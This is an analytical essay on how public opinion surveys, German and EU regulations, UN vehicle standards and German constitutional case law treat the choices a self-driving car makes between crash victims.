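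Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person gains by avoiding a sacrifice that would benefit everyone if all of them made it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has a million people, each of whom sometimes walks and sometimes rides alone in their own self-driving car. Twelve times a year, a car must kill either its passenger or five pedestrians. That means 12 deaths a year if every car saves the greater number, and 60 if every car protects its passenger. An owner who alone switches to self-protection no longer risks dying as a passenger, and still walks among cars that save the greater number. Every owner has the same reason to switch, but if they all do, everyone's risk of dying is five times as high as if none had.

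The ethicists Gogoll and Müller treat the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off. They conclude that owners should have no say, and that an outside institution should impose the setting that saves the most lives. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the prediction behind this argument, that people left to choose will all end up protecting themselves. They asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians, alongside three other drivers whose choices in fact came from a computer script. Participants did not all protect themselves, and they were more likely to save the pedestrians when the other drivers did so. However, nobody's safety depended on these choices, so participants were much less tempted to be selfish than a real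 buyer would be.

A compulsory setting would solve the problem if people accepted it, but most participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys did not. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the middle of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warn that a mandate could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the switch from human drivers. Ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas, so even a short delay could outweigh the benefits of a better crash rule.

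They also caution that these attitudes come from the start of a public debate and may not last. Passengers can now ride in self-driving taxis and decide only whether to take a ride, so an unwillingness to buy a car with a particular setting is a weaker guide to how fast the technology will spread than it was in 2015.

### Letting owners choose

If a single compulsory rule puts buyers off, a regulator could let each owner pick a "personal ethical setting". Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan about this idea in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). The options were always saving the car's occupants, always saving pedestrians, always saving the greater number, and choosing at random.

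When asked which setting every car should have, 55.3% of the British respondents chose saving the most people and 54.6% of the Japanese respondents chose saving pedestrians. These were also the most popular settings for a car of their own, although in the UK the share fell to 45.7%. The gap between what people chose for every car and what they chose for their own was much smaller than in the American surveys, but it widened when the researchers asked people to imagine a young relative who would often be in the car, or often on foot.

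| Setting chosen for their own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Save occupants, with a young relative often in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Save pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Save pedestrians, with a young relative often on foot | 50% | 74% |

A parent's understandable wish to protect their own child cannot decide what the rule for strangers should be, because the parent of the other child at risk has an equal claim.

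Takaguchi and colleagues nevertheless favour giving owners a choice, at least at first. Before they mentioned any crash settings, 74% of the British and 82% of the Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy a self-driving car. Only 47% of the British would buy one if every car had to save its occupants, and 60% of the Japanese would if every car had to save pedestrians. The "utility paradox" of their title is that a rule meant to save the most lives in a crash could increase deaths overall by keeping people in ordinary cars.

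The survey does not quite establish that choice would raise sales, because it had no question about how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. The 74% and 82% come from a question that left out who would die, and part of the later fall may reflect discomfort at thinking about that. A fairer comparison is with the 77% and 79% who would buy a car under at least one of the three compulsory settings. Even those figures may be too high for a system of choice, because buyers would also have to walk among cars that other owners had set to protect themselves.

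Takaguchi and colleagues also appeal to autonomy, which they think deserves particular respect when a person's own life is at stake. This is a good argument for letting owners who are alone in the car sacrifice themselves for others, but a poor one for letting them protect themselves at a pedestrian's expense, because the pedestrian's life is also at stake and the pedestrian has no control over the setting. The researchers acknowledge other drawbacks, including possible liability for owners and higher insurance premiums for those who don't choose to save the most people. They also suggest, as one option, allowing choice while human drivers are still common and imposing a single rule later. That would keep early sales up, but the state would eventually have to take away a protection that some owners had paid for.

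### Changing the viewpoint and the time to think

Self-interest can affect moral judgements as well as purchases. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) adapted the Moral Machine's pictures for seven studies in the United States and Denmark. They asked respondents to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In most studies, they also gave some people five seconds to answer and others at least 30 seconds.

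The first study asked people to choose between the death of one passenger and the death of one pedestrian. Of those who had to decide quickly, 21.5% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those who had time to think. Viewpoint made less difference. The pedestrian was sacrificed by 32.4% of people who imagined themselves as the passenger and 22.8% of those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Most people who imagined themselves in the car still chose to let the passenger die.

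Time to think mattered much more when there were two passengers. Among people who imagined being the lone pedestrian, 4.3% of those who had to decide quickly chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 60% of those who had time to think. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure fall back on a simple rule against harming pedestrians, and start counting lives when they can reflect.

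The online studies probably exaggerate the effect of time. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so the researchers excluded people who had answered too slowly or too quickly for their group, almost a quarter of the first sample. But people who answer slowly may think differently regardless of the time limit. The seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, enforced the limits and kept all 128 participants. There, extra time raised the share of decisions to kill pedestrians by 11 percentage points when people answered as observers or pedestrians, but by only three when they answered as passengers. Viewpoint mattered more in this study. With time to think, people chose to kill the pedestrians in 58% of cases when they answered as passengers and 43% when they answered as pedestrians. But each participant answered from all three viewpoints, which may have made the contrast more obvious.

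Two of the other studies show that responses can depend heavily on how a scenario is drawn. Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that respondents would kill the pedestrian instead, although nobody was driving. Frank and colleagues suspect that people still hold whoever sits in the driver's seat responsible. In another study, respondents were oddly lenient towards a pedestrian who crossed on red, possibly because they thought the traffic light was for the car. After the researchers redrew the lights for the laboratory study, crossing on red more than tripled the odds that people would kill the pedestrian. A regulator should disregard the effect of the seat and test any picture on a small group before using it on a large one.

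Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, looked for points on which passengers and pedestrians agree. Their first four experiments, with 1,390 people in Germany, posed dilemmas between one person and groups of up to ten. Participants who imagined being passengers were always the least willing to sacrifice the people in the car, and those who imagined being pedestrians were always the most willing. Yet most people in either role would give up their own life to save a group of others.

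People may say this because they don't want to look selfish. Mayer and colleagues therefore ran a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, who imagined being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. A third of them said directly whether they agreed that the car should kill the five to save them. The rest saw that statement together with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. Their answers therefore didn't reveal any individual's view of the crash.

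The answers together still show how many people would save themselves. If *s* is the share who would save themselves and *b* is the share born in those two months, the share answering "both or neither" is *sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*). Using German birth records, which give *b* as 15.8%, the researchers calculated that *s* was 40.1%, almost the same as the 41.0% who admitted it when asked directly. So the roughly 60% who say they would die for five strangers seem to mean it. A rule that saves the greater number still has to be justified to the roughly 40% who would save themselves.

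### Choosing without knowing who you would be

John Rawls proposed removing self-interest by having people choose the principles of a just society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. John Harsanyi used a similar idea but had the chooser assume an equal chance of being each person affected.

Karen Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned Harsanyi's version into an exercise. Participants imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people in a crash, one passenger and nine pedestrians. They would have a one in ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve, and nine in ten if it made the car stay on course. People who first did this kind of exercise were more likely to favour the greater number in a policy decision about self-driving cars. The effect also appeared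 in a medical dilemma and in a real choice between two charities. The researchers tested two other explanations, that the numbers in the exercise had stuck in people's minds and that any change of perspective would have had the same effect, and neither explained the result.

*Moral Decision Making*, a later article, objects that the exercise encourages selfishness, because the instructions told participants to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". For somebody with a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, self-interest also favours saving the most lives. Harsanyi's device is supposed to work this way, but it makes the answer given during the exercise little more than arithmetic. The useful evidence is that people still favoured saving the greater number afterwards, when nobody was asking them to be selfish.

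A different design avoids the problem by giving participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that selfishness favours neither outcome. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, had suggested that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy might close if they considered both positions. Members of the same team later ran an experiment with this design. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, report that support for saving the greater number still rose, and that people's willingness to buy a car that would do this came closer to their moral judgement.

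The effect may not last once people know their role. In their own studies in Italy, Bruno and colleagues gradually told participants more about their role. Support for saving the most lives was weaker when people knew they were personally involved, and the order of the information seemed to affect their answers. A regulator who used the exercise would have to vary where it appears in the survey.

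The veil also has a weakness. It filters out selfishness, but it can let through a prejudice that most people share. Suppose a car must hit either a doctor or a homeless person, and the respondent has an even chance of being either. The respondent is equally likely to die whether the rule is to spare the doctor or the homeless person, so someone who thinks less of homeless people can act on that prejudice without raising their own risk.

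This matters for age, on which the earlier surveys disagree most. During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants who should get a scarce ventilator (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). When participants did not know whether they would be the younger or the older patient, they became more likely to favour saving the younger one. The change was large among older participants, who had opposed favouring the young until they did the exercise. So the preference for the young probably doesn't come only from young people favouring themselves. The exercise cannot show whether it is fair to use age at all, and nobody in these two studies was choosing for a car.

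### Virtual reality and stated probabilities

People who choose from a drawing of a crash might choose differently if they saw the car coming. Takaguchi and colleagues list 13 earlier studies of public preferences by method. Five used virtual reality or a driving simulator, and in all five the main preference was to save the most people, as it was in most of the online surveys. The five studies are not fully independent, because two of them analyse the same group of 189 people.

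Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, put 184 people into virtual scenes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could either hit two pedestrians or endanger its own two occupants by driving into a parked van or over a cliff, depending on the scene. Participants preferred to endanger the occupants an estimated 99% of the time with the van, but 53% of the time with the cliff. Passengers were less willing than the others to go over the cliff, while the participant's role made no clear difference with the van.

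Most text surveys would describe both scenes the same way, as a choice between killing the car's occupants and killing the pedestrians. The people in the headsets seem to have noticed that a passenger is likely to survive hitting a van. Much of the conflict between passengers and pedestrians may therefore come from surveys that present death as certain.

Virtual reality can also measure what people do as drivers, which may differ from what they think a car should do. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luzuriaga and others in which people who programmed a car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people who steered one in a simulator. A regulator decides how cars should be programmed, so the responses of the people who programmed a car are closer to what it needs. The simulator results are more useful for predicting which rules passengers will find hard to accept.

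De Melo and colleagues replaced certain death with stated probabilities of serious injury. In their first experiment, participants were asked to imagine themselves as the driver, who faced the same chance of serious injury as each of five pedestrians. That chance ranged from 10% to 90%. Swerving always cut the expected number of injuries by four fifths, so someone who cared only about that total would have swerved every time. But participants became less willing to swerve as the danger rose. They seem to have given extra weight to a serious threat to the driver.

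In another experiment, 111 participants set the threshold of risk to the pedestrians above which the car should swerve. If the stated risk applies to each of the five pedestrians, minimising expected injuries would mean swerving once that risk passed a fifth of the driver's. If the driver's risk were 50%, the car would swerve when each pedestrian's risk went above 10%. Participants' thresholds rose linearly with the driver's risk, but less than one for one, so they would sometimes accept a greater risk to the driver than to the pedestrians. Engineers can use these answers directly because a car's planning software already works with probabilities.

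Uncertainty also makes people more cautious about swerving. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study by Meder and colleagues in which people generally wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard, even when this did not minimise the expected harm. Staying in lane follows the normal rules of driving and keeps the car under better control. People judged a swerve much more harshly after learning that the crash had ended badly, but their view of staying in lane changed less. Regulators should therefore collect opinions before respondents know how a crash turned out.

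The lowest chance of serious injury that de Melo and colleagues tested was 10%, which is far greater than the risks that a car divides among road users in ordinary traffic.

### What people believe the law says

Public opinion would be a circular basis for law if people took their opinions from the law. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, the legal scholar Bert Huang (2019) tested whether they do, using 952 American adults. In his scenario, a self-driving car swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. It can seriously injure both of them, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its owner, who is in the back seat. Each respondent read one of three statements about the law, then learned that the car had swerved into the ditch, and judged that decision.

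| What respondents read about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car must put its passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| The car must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| The law says nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

The crash and the car's decision were the same for everyone, so the statement about the law must have caused the rise from 30.6% to 45.0% in the last column. But even when the sacrifice broke the law, nearly twice as many people called it required as called it prohibited.

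Huang acknowledges that some respondents may have guessed the purpose of the study, because they answered a question about the law before giving their judgement. He also tested only one story, and an imaginary law with no stated penalties. People who have lived with a real law for years might absorb it more deeply.

Huang's main worry is a feedback loop in which a legislature picks a rule, the public starts to judge crashes by it, and the legislature then cites public approval as proof that it chose well. A regulator can guard against this by measuring opinion before announcing a rule, or by randomly varying what respondents read about the law, as Huang did. A law could also soften opposition to compulsory settings in the same way, although he did not ask whether people would buy the car.

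Lawmakers would still be blamed if they said nothing. Among the 106 or so respondents who thought the sacrifice morally prohibited, 66% held the company that made the system partly responsible, 43% the lawmakers, and only 32% the owner.

### Which preferences survive

| Preference | Result of the checks | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Save several people rather than one | Most people hold it in either role and in private, and the veil strengthens it. Support falls as the danger to the driver rises. | Treat it as real public support, with a large minority opposed |
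| Save one pedestrian rather than one passenger | It weakens when people have time to think or imagine being the passenger. | Give it limited weight |
| Stay in lane and brake | People favour it when outcomes are uncertain, even at some cost in expected harm. | Ask about it again with realistic probabilities |
| Save the young | It survives the veil for ventilators, but for cars it depends on whether the survey offers equal treatment. | Leave it open, and do not count the veil as proof of fairness |
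| Protect my own family | It changes sides when the relative gets out of the car. | Screen it out of the rule, but expect it to affect sales |
| No compulsory setting | The main evidence dates from 2015 and mixes moral views with self-interest. | Use it to predict resistance |
| Spare the passenger in the back seat | It rests on a false idea of who is driving. | Discard it |

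## What legislators, regulators and their advisers have decided

Few official texts deal with dilemmas. Germany's are the most detailed, and the European Union adopted part of them. Most other governments regulate how safe a self-driving car must be overall, which leaves the manufacturer to decide how it chooses between victims. The German and European texts forbid a car to choose victims by personal characteristics, but they don't settle whether it should save five people rather than one.

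### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, the chairman of the consumer federation and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the ministry (BMVI) published their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, which contains 20 rules, four of which bear on dilemmas.

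Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, for example by limiting where the cars operate, fitting better brakes and sensors, and warning people at risk.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The Commission knew that a car following this rule might swerve into a road tanker to spare a pedestrian and cause an oil spill, or cut off a city's electricity by hitting a power installation. It still kept the rule, because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

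Rule 8 covers the choice between one human life and another. The Commission wrote that such decisions depend on the particular situation and that nobody can program them to be "ethically unquestionable". A court judges a human driver afterwards, in light of the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance and in general terms. The Commission wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons from real crashes. In the meantime, rule 8 contains no instructions for engineers, but a car facing such a choice will still act in some way, even if nobody has approved what it does.

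Rule 9 has four parts:

- A car must not distinguish between people by "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".
- Nobody may "offset victims against one another".
- Manufacturers may be justified in programming cars, in general terms, so that fewer people are hurt.
- People who are "involved in the generation of mobility risks" must not sacrifice people who are not.

The first part clearly rules out any preference for children over the elderly. The second and third seem to contradict each other, and the fourth depends on who counts as involved.

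### Reducing injuries without offsetting victims

The Commission defended the third part by arguing that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a crash. A program that causes fewer injuries makes everyone safer, so everyone has a reason to accept it beforehand, including the person it later kills. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

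The argument applies only if the program reduces the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". Program B clearly fails this condition in Awad and colleagues' invented figures, because passengers get nearly all the benefit. Program A helps both groups about equally, so it would pass unless "equal" means exactly equal. Always saving the larger group is harder to defend by this condition than it looks, because someone who usually cycles alone will more often be the one person the car hits than one of the five it spares.

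The Commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It held that killing or seriously injuring someone is always wrong and that nobody has a duty to die for others. A manufacturer may therefore program cars to injure fewer people in general, but not to make that sacrifice. These two rules are hard to separate, because a general program determines what the car does in each case. A car that steers into one cyclist to miss five pedestrians injures fewer people by sacrificing one, which the Commission forbids.

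The most workable reading is that manufacturers may use anything that reduces the harm without shifting it onto somebody else, such as earlier braking or a slower impact, but may not aim the car at a person who was safe. This does not settle cases in which everybody is already in danger. In the example of the mother and child, staying on course kills both and swerving either way kills one. The Commission thought it "would appear reasonable" to require the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people, but its members could not agree and asked for further studies.

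In the Commission's view, every such death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. The Commission compared such a death to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly.

### People who are not involved

The last part of rule 9 could protect either people who were in no danger until the car turned towards them, or people who did not help to create the danger. The wording supports the second reading, because it refers to who generates the risk, not who is threatened by it. On that reading, passengers in a self-driving car are involved because the car is on the road for their sake, while a person sitting outside a café is not. However, the Commission never defined "involved" or explained whether cyclists, other drivers or pedestrians crossing the road count as involved.

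It also held that the state must not require a car's user to sacrifice their own life for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. The two principles are compatible in some cases. If a rock falls in front of a car and the car can avoid it only by driving across a crowded pavement, the car must not do so, even if the passenger dies.

They conflict when the brakes fail and people are crossing ahead. If those pedestrians count as uninvolved, driving on would sacrifice them for the passenger, but swerving into a barrier would force the passenger to die for them. One could argue that a car that merely stays on course does not "sacrifice" anybody, but the Commission did not take a position on this. Rule 9 does not give pedestrians priority over passengers, or passengers priority over pedestrians.

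### The German Act of 2021

Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the Commission's results. In 2021 parliament amended the Road Traffic Act. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation.

Section 1e of the amended Act lists the equipment that such a vehicle must have. This includes an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

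1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life or property, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
3. If the car cannot avoid endangering human life whichever way it goes, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics.

These requirements are binding. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2023), lists the section 1e equipment and a manufacturer's declaration among the conditions for an operating permit.

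Parliament adopted the Commission's ban on personal characteristics and its priority for human life, but left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. Section 1e also contains no rule on whether the number of people at risk should matter. That number is not a personal characteristic, so the third requirement does not stop a car from taking it into account, and the first gives manufacturers an argument for doing so. Constitutional case law may support the opposite view. If one manufacturer's car stayed in its lane and killed three people, while another's swerved in the same situation and killed one, both companies could claim to have complied with section 1e.

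The Act leaves two other practical gaps. It does not define personal characteristics, so a lawyer could argue about whether crossing on a red light is one, although conduct seems different in kind from age or gender. It also contains no instructions on probability, and a car's planning software needs them. If one path carries a 1% risk of killing somebody and the other is certain to break three people's legs, giving life the highest priority might mean choosing the broken legs, or only giving the risk of death extra weight.

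### The European Union's version

The EU requires type approval, which means an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles and repeats the German ban. Where a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

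The next provision goes further than section 1e by forbidding manufacturers to put the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of people outside it. A car that always saves its own passengers would break this rule, so the EU could not offer owners the choice of settings that Takaguchi and colleagues propose if one of the settings did this. Manufacturers could still treat the two groups equally or put people outside first.

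Under a third provision, the car's avoidance strategy "should" take account of how vulnerable road users are, which is weaker than the "shall" in the other two. The regulation uses "vulnerable road users" for groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, so vulnerability seems to depend mainly on how somebody is travelling. But a small child is also easier to kill than an adult. A car may slow down for a child at the kerb, because the ban on weighting applies only once a risk to life is unavoidable. In a true dilemma, a cautious manufacturer would consider whether a person is on foot or in a car and ignore how old they look.

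The regulation is much less specific about everyday driving, and gives regulators little they could enforce to protect the cyclist beside the truck. It requires "appropriate distances" from other road users and forbids unreasonable risk, which it defines as a higher overall risk, to occupants and others combined, than comparable manual driving. Program B would easily meet this standard because it sharply reduces total deaths. The provision that protects people outside the car does not clearly apply to Program B, because it is in the part on emergencies.

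These rules are in force, but so far they cover few cars. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), driverless vehicles have entered the market under a small-series scheme that allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The 2026 amendment prepares for unlimited numbers only for automated parking, and it does not change the provisions on dilemmas.

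### When a car may leave its lane

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a technical standard, has more exact rules on whether a car may swerve. It governs automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A person must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty register.

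The car may make an emergency manoeuvre only when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent it. At 60 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 28 metres to stop, and at 130 km/h about 130 metres, so any stationary obstacle closer than that counts. The car then brakes as hard as necessary and may steer within its lane. Three conditions matter most if it is to cross the lane marking:

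- It must have enough information about what is in front, beside and behind to judge the danger of crossing.
- Crossing must be at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in its path.

The car also must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably, and it should avoid a late swerve if the danger was within range of its sensors earlier.

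The third condition settles a whole class of dilemmas without mentioning ethics. If a minibus carrying five people has stopped in front of the car and a motorcyclist is in the next lane, the car must brake and stay in its lane, because the rule has no exception for a smaller collision that prevents a larger one. The rule resembles the Commission's view that a car should not be aimed at somebody who was safe, but an engineer can test a car's compliance with the rule on a track.

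The second condition is less precise, because it leaves unclear whether a swerve has to be as safe for each person or only for everyone taken together. Suppose braking leaves the car's only occupant with a 10% risk of serious injury, while swerving cuts this to 2% but exposes the motorcyclist to a 3% risk. The combined risk falls from 10% to 5%, but the motorcyclist is worse off.

Regulation 157 was not written for robotaxis on city streets, where pedestrians step off kerbs and a swerve is likely to involve one of them.

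| | Personal characteristics | Number of people at risk | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission | Forbidden | General reduction of injuries may be justifiable, but no offsetting of victims | No sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Forbidden | No rule | No rule |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Forbidden | No rule | Must not rank below passengers |
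| UN Regulation 157 | No rule | No rule | No swerving into another road user |

### Regulating overall safety instead

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations are built around the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

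A manufacturer can meet a standard of this kind without explaining whom its car would hit in a dilemma. Dilemmas are so rare that they barely affect the total number of injuries. Comparing the car with a careful driver also gives little guidance, because careful drivers get into fewer emergencies but act on reflex in them, like everyone else.

The forum adopted the same technical requirements in two legal forms. One is Global Technical Regulation 26. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, the UK and Russia, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind anyone directly, but each party is expected to begin putting it into national law or explain in writing why it cannot, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American regulator.

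The other form is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was still pending in December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so a government that wanted a rule on dilemmas could propose one.

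**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials must take into account when they decide whether a vehicle drives itself safely enough. The government must write the principles with the aim of making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety in Great Britain as a whole. The Act contains no rule on choosing between victims, but it leaves most of the Statement's content open, so the Statement could still deal with how risk is divided among road users. The government opened a call for evidence on the principles in June 2025, and at that time planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

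**United States.** The federal government regulates vehicles, while the states regulate driving. In its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to resolve ethical conflicts consciously, and to develop the algorithms for this openly with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. The guidance that replaced it a year later, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, omitted the section on ethics. NHTSA is now writing new guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposed topics include safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and the capabilities a system should have, and that the public can comment until July 2027. State rules deal mostly with permits, insurance and traffic violations. Since July 2026, for example, California has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

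**China.** At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation that was based on the UN draft but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In June, China voted for the global regulation and told the meeting it was willing to implement it.

### The reasons officials give

The German Commission gave the fullest account of why the state should not rank lives. Its main argument was that people have equal dignity, so their age or health cannot make them more or less worth saving, and that using one person to rescue others treats that person as an instrument. This is a strong argument against weighting lives by personal characteristics. It is less decisive on whether to save the greater number, as the Commission's own disagreement about people already in danger shows.

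The Commission's second reason was autonomy. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing. In an ordinary car, the driver can choose to go over the cliff or to risk the children's lives. In an automated one, a programmer has already made that choice, so even a correct decision is not the driver's own. The Commission saw a danger of paternalism if the state prescribed the decision. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, discussed its work in an interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" (TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*).

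This objection is weaker for a robotaxi, because the passenger has no steering wheel and could not have made the decision. Even without a law, the decision does not return to the individual, because the programmer still makes it.

The third reason was technical. In 2017 no car had enough information to reliably predict how badly each possible crash would injure each person, and the Commission doubted that general rules could cover every situation. That is still a good reason not to write detailed rules about injuries, but it does not justify having no rule at all, because the Commission accepted a simple rule on property and animals despite known exceptions. The same reasoning could support a simple rule for cases where everyone is already in danger and the car can tell that one path has fewer people in it.

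International regulators have given a different kind of reason. UN News presents the 2026 rules as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches, give manufacturers clarity and strengthen public trust. These are reasons to have a common safety standard, but they do not explain why it should leave dilemmas aside. Part of the explanation is probably diplomatic, since a text that needs the agreement of the United States, China, Russia and the European Union is easier to pass without a clause on whose life to save.

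### Whom the authorities consulted

The German Commission relied on experts and did not survey the public. It held five plenary meetings, took test drives and spent one session in January 2017 hearing from specialists in ethics, engineering, data protection and industry. Rule 12 gives people a right to information about the technology, but not a right to be consulted about it. The Moral Machine was already collecting answers then, but its results appeared more than a year after the Commission had finished.

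Before the German parliament passed the 2021 Act, its transport committee held a hearing on 3 May 2021 that was public in the sense that anyone could follow it. The hearing papers include a written statement by one of the experts, who had help from specialists in the ethics of algorithms (Bundestag, 2021).

Interested groups could comment on the draft EU regulation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the proposed tests concentrated on how automated vehicles deal with other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. This was in effect a criticism of how risk would be distributed, because a car that has passed few tests with cyclists may be less safe for them, whatever its emergency rules are.

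NHTSA gave the American public 30 days in early 2026 to comment on the draft global regulation. It asked whether the requirements were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with US standards, how they might affect innovation and what data people could offer. None of its questions concerned whom a car should protect. The United States voted for the regulation that June, and the comments do not appear in the record of the vote. Britain's Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety before they settle the principles.

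All of these exercises invite responses from people who already follow the subject, so they collect arguments and expertise but cannot show what most people want. They can still put a moral question on the agenda, as happened in May 2026 when an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals, proposed that the UN regulation should count animals as road users. Other experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal again in Brussels in July.

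## How judges would assess a car's choice between victims

When a self-driving car kills somebody, a court may have to decide the case even if lawmakers left the ethical question open. Survey respondents are given the facts, but a court has to establish them from sensor logs and expert witnesses. Judges must follow statutes and earlier rulings, and they must give the losing side reasons for their decision. A poll of what most people would have wanted does not normally count as a reason. Judges also answer only the question the parties bring, which may be whether a law is valid, whether somebody committed a crime, or who should pay.

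Suppose an empty self-driving car rounds a bend and there are three people in the road, too close for it to stop in time. It swerves onto the pavement and kills someone standing there. If it had braked and stayed on course, it would have killed all three. No court appears to have ruled on a crash like this, so predictions of how judges would assess it have to be based on existing law.

### German constitutional law

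The nearest German precedent concerns aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to kill people with it and nothing else could stop them. Six people who often flew challenged this power and won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

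The Court ruled this way because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons for this purpose, and because shooting down the plane would violate the right to life and the dignity of the innocent people on board. The state would be treating them as objects, "killed as a means to save others". The Court did not compare the number of people on the plane with the number on the ground. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, because they had created the danger and could end it by giving up.

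The Court also rejected several arguments that a car manufacturer might want to use:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The Court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It does not matter that the passengers would soon die anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left. Nobody could be sure that they would die, either.
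- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

For the same reasons, judges would probably strike down a law that required the car to swerve onto the pavement. The person standing there was in no danger until the car turned, and so has an even stronger claim than the airline passengers. Judges would probably uphold a law that required the car to brake and stay on course, although more people would die.

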